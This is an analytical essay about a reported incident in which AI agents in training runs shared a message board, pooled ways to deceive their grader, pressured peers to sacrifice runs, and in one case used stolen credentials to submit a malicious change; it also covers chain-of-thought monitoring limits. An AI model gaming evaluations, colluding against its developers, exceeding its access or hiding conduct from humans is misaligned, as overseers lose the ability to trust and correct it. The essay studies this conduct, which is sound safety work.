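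About 95% of the agents ran on the same weights, so an agent might regard another copy's success as its own. It would then have no reason to prefer its own run and would readily give it up to save two others.

An agent could also reason about copies without identifying with them. If all the copies decide alike, each agent's choice is in effect a rule for every copy in its position. In the earlier group of five, each agent has a 0.05 chance of passing, or 0.20 if one of the others gives up its run. Suppose the rule is that one copy, chosen at random, gives up its run. Before the draw, each copy has a 4/5 chance of keeping its run and then a 0.20 chance of passing, which is 0.16 overall. That is more than three times 0.05, so every copy would favor the rule before knowing which one will be chosen.

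The argument runs into difficulty when a copy learns that it is the one that has to give up its run. It now has no chance if it follows the rule and a 0.05 chance if it breaks it. Other copies would decide the same way, but that doesn't help this one, because nothing they do later can affect a run that has ended. The argument works only for an agent that follows the rule it would have chosen beforehand, even after learning that doing so leaves it no chance. People disagree about whether that is rational, and a language model could follow the rule without any such argument.

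There is little evidence that the July agents thought this way. In the reasoning that METR quotes or paraphrases, no agent mentions shared weights or argues that copies would choose alike. When the founder called its successor an "exact duplicate", it meant that the two had the same task. The agents' habit of writing "we" doesn't support the idea either. EARLY[big] wrote that a sacrifice would help the "team" but "forfeits our chance", so "our" referred to its own run, not the team.

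METR suggests that similarity helped the agents understand each other's terse messages. But an agent can understand a copy of itself without caring about it, and the five identical agents in *OpenSocialJax* did not cooperate reliably.

### Patterns from human writing

The agents may have helped because their situation resembled ones in which people help. Human writing describes soldiers who cover a retreat, patients who join a trial that will only help others, and colleagues who keep an awkward promise. A model trained on that writing may act the same way in a similar position.

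Agents on the board often thanked each other, apologised for false alarms and wished each other luck, as people do. One reasoned that it might be unfair to keep a discovery to itself, because many other agents had their own tasks and deadlines. It also noted that its task didn't tell it to help anyone and that the board was risky. Another helped to develop a tool partly for the "intellectual value", in METR's paraphrase, and partly because a peer might find it useful.

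This explanation fits KAM1196A best, which made what it called an "emotional check" and treated its promise as a reason in itself. In human writing, breaking a promise is shameful even when keeping it is pointless.

But nearly all language models learn from similar texts, and they don't all behave like this. Human writing is also full of deserters, cheats and people who look after themselves, so it can supply a pattern for whatever an agent does. Something else must determine which pattern the agent follows, such as later training or the way its peers describe the situation. The human language may also have accompanied the act without doing much to cause it.

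### How the predictions differ

To make the explanations easier to compare, each row below shows what we would expect to change an agent's behaviour if that row's explanation were the whole truth.

| Explanation | Agent's own remaining chance | Number of agents helped | Order or plain request | Copies or other models | Chance of return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group reward | Gives up even a good chance if the others gain more | More help when more agents benefit | No difference if both carry the same information | No difference, unless the model trained only with copies | No effect |
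| Orders from peers | Little effect | Little effect | Orders work much better | No difference | No effect |
| Little to lose | Helps only when its chance is close to zero | No effect | No difference | No difference | No effect |
| Something in return | Takes a risk only if this might raise its own chance | No effect in itself | No difference, unless obeying earns favours | No difference | Help stops once nothing can come back |
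| Helping other copies | Gives up even a good chance if the copies gain more | More help when more copies benefit | No difference | Much more help for copies | No effect |
| Human writing | More sacrifice in hopeless positions | One familiar teammate may matter more than hundreds of strangers | Appeals to promises, fairness and loyalty work best | Depends on who seems to be a teammate | More help for those that have helped before |

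The row on human writing is the vaguest, because stories about helping suggest many different behaviours. The row on group reward assumes that the model learned to care about results. If it only learned the habits that used to produce good results, such as answering every request, its behaviour might be closer to what the row on orders describes.

### What the recorded cases show

Many of the volunteers were nearly finished or poisoned, but this is weak evidence that they helped because they had little to lose, since the recruiters had picked them for being in that state. If every agent on the board had been equally willing to end its run, the recruiters would still have approached the ones with the least left, and the list of volunteers would look much the same. Nobody recruited the first volunteers, but they raise a similar problem, because their experiment only worked if the agent submitted,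 and agents with plenty of budget left had no occasion to try it yet.

Agent 49903 is more useful evidence here, because nobody had selected it for having poor prospects. It had something to lose, and it behaved as it should if it cared most about its own chances. Under full group reward, it should also have estimated what its experiment was worth to the others and compared that with its own risk. The printed passage contains several estimates, but none is clearly about the others. That counts against a strong form of the group-reward explanation, although METR printed only an extract and other agents had already shown that such reports could arrive.

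The number of agents helped comes up mainly when agents argue for helping. ARVO36861B told KAM1196A that its test would save "hundreds", and KAM1196A repeated that the result had "high value to many". Both statements fit group reward, but METR describes no agent that refused because too few others would benefit, and no pair of similar requests that differed only in how many agents they would help.

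Orders seem to have swayed EARLY[big], which dropped its objection after other agents told it to go ahead. The obedience explanation predicts this, but people also give in to group pressure, and human writing often describes them doing so. EARLY[big] gave a different reason, that its prospects might already be close to zero.

But several agents took up 49903's idea without orders on 9 July, before the successor had appointed any recruiters, and one of them called its own act altruistic. An assignment wasn't always enough to make an agent help, since KAM1196A tried to delay after promising.

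The clearest evidence that the agents weren't helping only to get something back comes from the reports they sent after submission, when they knew the chance of a return was zero or very close to it. Self-interest may well explain most of the ordinary work on the board, where an agent could expect to use the result itself.

The published evidence doesn't show whether agents helped copies of themselves more than they helped other models. The larger of METR's two sets of transcripts contains 1,074 from the internal model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol, so both took part. METR also doesn't report whether agents could tell which model had written a message.

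A single case does little to show which explanation is right, even when the agent's reasoning is on record. At different moments, KAM1196A mentioned obeying the collective, the value of the result to many others, its own poor prospects, fairness and its promise. Four of the six explanations would predict these reasons, and a fifth, helping other copies, would also predict its concern for the total. The agent did not mention the sixth, the hope of getting something back.

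### Agents that had already solved their tasks

Some of the agents on the board had working answers to their own tasks and helped anyway. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's three investigators, agreed in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that there were such agents, but said the investigators weren't sure of the exact numbers. They believe that the overwhelming majority of agents active on the board had impossible tasks and that a number of others did not.

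V8SAME may be an example. It got the real answer to its task from the software it was meant to break into. It then told the board that this matched the answer the group had worked out by other means, so that agents with different tasks could trust the group's method. METR doesn't state whether V8SAME had solved its task in the intended way. If it hadn't, it faced the same worry about the grader as the other agents.

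An agent that really had solved its task had no further use for a general way past the grader. Its help is therefore hard to explain by self-interest, unless it hoped for a favour in return, and it needed few. It also didn't help because its run was worthless, since it was among the agents with the most to lose.

The agent gave up little by confirming an answer, since doing so takes one line of text and doesn't put the answer at risk. In the rule above, *p* was tiny again, this time because helping took so little and not because the agent's chances were poor. Such help shows that the agents had some readiness to help that didn't depend on expecting to fail. Group reward, habits learned from human writing and identification with copies could all produce it. So could obedience if somebody had asked for the confirmation, which is unclear from METR's account.

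These agents would be much stronger evidence for group reward if they had also risked their answers. Neither METR nor the published part of the interview describes an agent that did. The closest case is DUPB, which told the board that it was not poisoned, but taking that risk would have helped DUPB with its own task.

If training rewarded finishing quickly, a model trained only on its own score should submit its answer and stop. It would then also be odd that an agent that already had its answer stayed on the board. Group reward would explain the delay, but so would checking the answer. OpenAI has not disclosed whether it penalised long runs.

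### Which explanations can hold together

Several of the six explanations together fit the cases better than any one alone. Human writing and training with the collaboration tool could have made the model generally willing to help peers and answer their requests. Poisoning and small budgets then made some runs look worthless, which removed the agents' main reason to refuse when recruiters gave them an order, a promise or a number. Most agents may have joined shared projects in the first place because they expected to benefit.

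In such a combination, the other causes can take effect when an agent has little to lose. This part of the explanation is probably the best supported, because agents and recruiters both kept returning to it and 49903 withdrew when it had something to protect. Still, the argument that they had little to lose may only have made agents comfortable with something they would have done anyway.

Group reward could be part of the combination, but no recorded case clearly needs it as an explanation. EARLY[big], KAM1196A and the "permadeath" volunteer had all come to think their own prospects were poor. The first volunteers put their grades at some risk, but they don't weigh that risk in the reasoning METR prints, so it can't show that they accepted a real loss for a larger gain to others.

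Group reward and obedience are the hardest explanations to tell apart from the published record, because the same kind of training could produce both. If OpenAI credits subagents with their team's result, it reinforces whatever they did in successful teams, including following assignments and caring about the outcome. A subagent with a competent leader would act the same way under either explanation. The two would lead to different behavior only when an agent receives an order that would plainly hurt the group, or sees a way to help that nobody has asked for. The volunteers of 9 July came close to the second situation, and they helped. But they were acting on an idea that another agent had just posted, so obedience could still explain their help if they were used to following suggestions as well as orders.

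## How can such behaviour be told apart from genuine cooperation?

An agent that helps because a message told it to may or may not be cooperating, depending on how we define the word. Biologists look at why a habit of helping exists, philosophers of action at how the participants' plans fit together, and psychologists at what the helper ultimately wants. The same act can therefore count as cooperation or altruism in one field but not the others.

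### Standards from three fields

Biologists define cooperation as behaviour that benefits another individual and that natural selection favoured at least partly because of that benefit. McCullough and Pedersen follow West and colleagues in using this definition, which excludes behaviour that benefits others only as a by-product. The definition applies to habits more than to single acts, so a bird's alarm call can count as cooperation even when no other bird hears it. For a trained model, the nearest equivalent of selection is reinforcement. An agent's habit of answering questions is cooperation in this sense if training strengthened it because the answers helped other agents.

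In 1992 the philosopher Michael Bratman described a more demanding standard called shared cooperative activity. Agent Communications Vault's *Shared Cooperative Activity* summarises his three conditions. Each participant must respond to the other's intentions and actions (mutual responsiveness), intend the joint activity itself and not just some result of its own (commitment to the joint activity), and be prepared to help the other if needed (commitment to mutual support). Strangers on a crowded pavement adjust to each other to avoid colliding, but they aren't taking a walk together. *Shared Agency in Modest Sociality* lists the conditions of a later version, including common knowledge of what everyone intends.

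Bratman treats an intention as a plan that a person has settled on and that shapes their later decisions. An agent that posts a plan, keeps to it and changes it when a peer objects is doing something similar. So it makes sense to compare his conditions with what the agents did, without first deciding whether they have minds.

Psychological altruism is the hardest of these standards to test because it concerns the helper's ultimate goal. The psychologist Daniel Batson treats altruism as a motivation to raise another individual's welfare (McCullough, 2019, *Behavioral Altruism is an Unhelpful Scientific Category*), and he devised experiments to separate this motivation from selfish ones. In the best known, from 1981, students watched a woman called Elaine apparently receive electric shocks, and could offer to take her place. Those who refused had to watch either two of the ten rounds or all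 ten. Batson and his colleagues also led half the students to believe that Elaine shared their values and interests, expecting this to increase empathy.

People who help only to stop feeling upset should leave when leaving is easy. This fits the students who thought Elaine was unlike them, since only 18% offered to take her place when they could leave early, compared with 64% when they would have had to keep watching. Among those who thought she was like them, 91% offered even when they could leave early.

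Batson's general test for altruism is to give people an easier way to reach a selfish goal and see whether they still help. Critics have replied that empathy may make people feel that the other person is partly themselves. This objection would be even harder to rule out with copies of one model. The test also relies on the helper having some goal in mind, since an agent that helps purely out of habit might keep helping in every condition and so look like an altruist.

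### An answer, a handover and a sacrifice

A typical free answer came from an agent called LIBRAW42535. Another agent, 9180, had asked it to share a technique. LIBRAW42535 replied that it didn't have the one 9180 needed, but offered to review 9180's work and listed what it would need to see.

Answering like this may well be cooperation in the biologist's sense, though OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* doesn't specify whether training rewarded the benefit to the recipient. By Bratman's standard, LIBRAW42535 was responsive, but the two agents had no joint activity yet, so the exchange was more like giving directions to a stranger. As for altruism, LIBRAW42535 could apparently have ignored the question without penalty, much as Batson's students could leave early, so it is less likely to have answered in order to escape pressure. But developers train language models above all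 to answer questions, so the reply could also have been pure habit.

The board founder's handover of notes to its successor fits Bratman's conditions much better. The founder reasoned, "We should respond with notes, collaborate." In METR's paraphrase, the successor noted that it didn't need to check something the founder had already checked, and that it should thank the founder and coordinate with it. The two had the same task, and the successor planned its work around what the founder had done. The evidence of mutual support is weaker, because METR doesn't describe the successor helping with the founder's own attempt.

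A biologist, however, might not call the handover cooperation. If the founder's habit of writing up its work came from keeping notes for its own use, the benefit to other agents played no part in creating the habit. The founder's reasoning also doesn't show concern for the newcomer, because it was about who could continue the research, much as a scholar might leave an unfinished manuscript to a colleague mainly for the sake of the book.

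The standards divide differently over KAM1196A's promise to risk its run, which ARVO36861B pressed it to keep. A biologist would ask whether training taught the model to give up runs because others gained, and nothing public shows that it did. The pressure wouldn't matter to a biologist. Biologists count honeybee workers' restraint in laying eggs as altruism, even though other workers eat the eggs they do lay, which makes laying less worthwhile.

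By Bratman's standard, the pressure matters a great deal. When KAM1196A tried to delay, ARVO36861B repeated its demand, and METR describes no offer of help. URI23816B was also recruited, but a dozen or more agents seem to have contributed to its experiment before it submitted. That was much closer to a joint activity, so a sacrifice can fit Bratman's conditions if the other agents support the volunteer while they still can.

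Batson distinguishes concern for another individual from concern for a group and from loyalty to a principle. KAM1196A gave reasons of the last two kinds. It cited the value of the result "to many", which is concern for a group, and it cited fairness and its promise, which are matters of principle. It expressed no concern for any particular agent, so its reasons weren't altruistic in Batson's sense, though they weren't purely selfish either.

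| | Biologist's cooperation | Bratman's shared cooperative activity | Psychological altruism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free answer | Plausible, depending on what training rewarded | Responsive, but no joint activity yet | Possible, but habit would look the same |
| Handover of notes | Doubtful if the habit came from keeping notes for oneself | Good fit | Little sign; the concern seems to be for the research |
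| Sacrifice under pressure | Unknown; the pressure makes no difference | Poor fit for KAM1196A, better for URI23816B | Little sign; the stated reasons concern the group and the promise |

### Did the agents volunteer?

People who volunteer know roughly what they are giving up and can refuse. The July agents seem to have been able to refuse. METR describes no punishment for refusing, and agent 49903 withdrew from an experiment it had proposed. Another agent saw signs of the attack on Hugging Face, judged it malicious and stayed out of it.

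The pressure on KAM1196A was therefore persuasion rather than force. The philosopher Blomberg assumes that people who share a cooperative intention can't physically force each other to carry it out in a particular way. Bratman, in a passage that Butterfill quotes, allows that people may still share an intentional activity when there is coercion, though what they do then "seems ill-described as a cooperative activity". METR reports nothing about KAM1196A or EARLY[big] that amounts to coercion.

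Reminding a partner of a promise can be a normal part of acting together. Bratman (2008) discusses Margaret Gilbert's view that people who act together make a joint commitment, which entitles each to hold the others to their part. On that view, we would expect a partner to send a message like ARVO36861B's "please honor commit".

When KAM1196A agreed to go ahead, it thought its run was almost worthless, as ARVO36861B had told it. In contract law, a person can often undo an agreement they made because of a false statement, even if the other side believed the statement. By the same reasoning, KAM1196A's consent was flawed even if ARVO36861B believed what it said.

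A false belief affects each standard differently. Someone who gives away a valuable painting because they think it is worthless loses a lot but isn't being very generous. A biologist would count the actual loss, which makes the poisoned agents' sacrifices larger than the agents realised. A psychologist would count the loss the agents expected, which makes the same sacrifices weaker evidence of altruism. Bratman's conditions are hardly affected, because people who search together for treasure that doesn't exist are still searching together.

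The claim that agents volunteered is also weaker because the recruiters did not run the risks themselves. Patients can still consent when medical researchers ask them to take risks the researchers don't share, but ethics committees check what those patients are told. Nobody on the message board was responsible for checking what agents were told, and URI23816B received a false forecast along with the useful advice.

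A more basic doubt is whether the agents thought they could decline requests. If a model complies with any confident request, its agreement isn't evidence of willingness. KAM1196A and EARLY[big] both hesitated, so they weren't quite that compliant.

The agents that took up 49903's suggestion on 9 July can be said to have volunteered, since METR does not describe anyone pressing them. KAM1196A and EARLY[big] are better described as having given in.

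### Can written reasoning reveal a motive?

A model's chain of thought is the text it writes while working towards an answer or action. There are good reasons not to dismiss this text as written for show. OpenAI found that its models wrote very openly in their chains of thought about trying to deceive the grader. METR looked for evidence that agents planned to manipulate their own chains of thought to fool the grader, and found none. METR also notes that OpenAI tries not to train on this text, which makes it less likely that models learn to make it look good.

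An agent's honest account of its behaviour can still be wrong, because something can drive a model's choice without appearing in its explanation. In 2025, Anthropic researchers slipped hints about the answer into multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 only 39% of the time.

Those models were old by July 2026, and they could use the hints without much reasoning. Google DeepMind researchers found, also in 2025, that models had much more trouble hiding what they were doing from a monitor when the task was hard enough to require written reasoning. This suggests that some parts of the July agents' reasoning deserve more trust than others. Agent 49903 compared several probabilities before it withdrew, and the comparison probably affected its decision. Calling an act fair or helpful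 takes only a few words, and the agent might have done the same thing without writing them.

The published excerpts have their own problems. METR's private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 verbatim passages, but OpenAI limited the published report to thirty. In the published report, the word "altruistic" appears in the agents' reasoning only where METR is paraphrasing, so readers can't tell whether the agents used the word. METR prints one of these paraphrased passages twice, with slightly different wording each time. "Sacrifice", "obey collective" and "help broader ecosystem" do appear in verbatim passages.

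GPT-5.6 Sol, which found most of the passages, tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project, with a harmless-looking description. Sol's account didn't make the deception clear. When METR asked for a second review, another Sol agent suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound worse than it was, partly because the other agents on the board had approved it. A reviewer that excuses behaviour because peers approved it is likely to view the agents' motives more favourably than a human reader would.

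Group results can't show whether individual agents are genuinely cooperating. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues found that simulated players' overall cooperation rose and fell much as people's did, although individual players followed different rules. They then replaced a fifth of the players with ones that chose at random and so had no motive to cooperate. On one of the networks, this raised the correlation with human cooperation over time from 0.62 to 0.74.

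### Who benefits from the cooperation?

Whether agents cooperate is a separate question from whom they help. Firms that fix prices may cooperate very well with each other at their customers' expense. Agents can similarly meet all of Bratman's conditions for cooperation while colluding, that is, cooperating against the intentions of the people they work for. OpenAI's and METR's examples vary on both questions.

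| | In line with what people intended | Against what people intended |
|---|---|---|
| Agents work together | Subagents divide up a task through OpenAI's official tool | The July agents pool ways to deceive the evaluation |
| An agent acts alone | An agent recognises the attack on Hugging Face as malicious and stays out of it | An agent in training, asked to recreate a piece of software, copies the hidden original |

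The July cooperation was clearly collusion in this sense. OpenAI had meant the agents to be isolated, and METR saw no agent conclude that the attack or other cheating was an intended part of its task. One agent acknowledged that its actions were out of scope but continued anyway, citing other agents' participation as one reason: "task impossible, peers doing it."

METR also searched all the transcripts for agents that considered telling a human what was happening. It found between three and six, but none told a human. Some raised their concerns on the message board instead, including one that called for urgent containment after seeing a private key in some logs.

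This isn't enough to show that the agents were more loyal to each other than to people. Some reasoned that reporting wasn't their job, or that there was no user to tell. But none looked for a way to report, so they may not have thought it mattered much.

Collusion is especially worrying when people use one AI system to check another. GPT-5.6 Sol took part in both the incident and METR's analysis of it, and METR worried that reading the transcripts might make Sol more inclined to collude with other agents. According to Mother Jones, Ryan Greenblatt saw no strong reason to expect the assisting agents to sabotage this investigation, but he doubts this will remain true in future ones.

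There are also strong reasons to let agents cooperate. OpenAI deliberately allows agents to communicate in some training and evaluation runs, and writes in its technical report that such communication is "not inherently problematic". A good subagent shares what it knows, warns others about dead ends and takes on work that won't count as its own success. The July agents did all of these things too. Cooperation can also restrain agents, as when one agent vetoed another's plan to email a researcher from someone else's account.

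Training agents never to help each other would give up the benefits of genuine cooperation. It would be better to teach them to distinguish authorised channels and purposes from unauthorised ones. This is difficult because an agent may see much the same message in both cases, from another agent that needs help.

### "Altruism" and "society"

Much of the public discussion describes the agents in human terms. According to Mother Jones, David Rein of METR, who did not work on the report, wrote that OpenAI had "a complex mini-society of AIs living in its infrastructure". Axios wrote that the agents "built an organization" and "sacrificed their own".

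Social language can be useful because it helps readers know what to look for. Anyone who thinks of the message board as a small society will expect rumours, customs, disputes over property and problems with false identities, and METR found all of these. Societies also pass their customs on to newcomers. After 13 July, another set of agents rediscovered the board, adopted the first group's practice of signing messages and sent many more signed messages than the first group. Strictly mechanical language would describe these events accurately but make them harder to anticipate.

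The same words can also mislead. "Society" suggests members with lasting interests and a shared life, but most of these agents worked side by side for a few days at most. "Sacrificed their own" sounds as if the group killed its members, but the volunteers carried out the experiments themselves, some of them under pressure. "Altruism" suggests concern for others, which nobody has shown that these agents have.

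Defining "altruism" by behaviour alone, as economists do, avoids that last problem but creates another. McCullough points out that under this definition, donating a kidney and holding a door open for a stranger are both altruistic, because in both cases the actor gives something up and someone else benefits. On the message board, the word would cover both posting a one-line answer and giving up a run, even though knowing that an agent had done one would not help much in predicting whether it would do the other.

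Words like "society" and "altruism" are easier to defend when they lead us to expect the right behaviour. "Society" implies shared customs, which was fairly accurate, since later agents learned the earlier ones' practices. "Altruism" in the psychological sense implies that agents will help without being pressed, and also when they know they have a lot to lose. The July agents often helped without being pressed, but METR describes no clear case of an agent helping when it knew it had a lot to lose.
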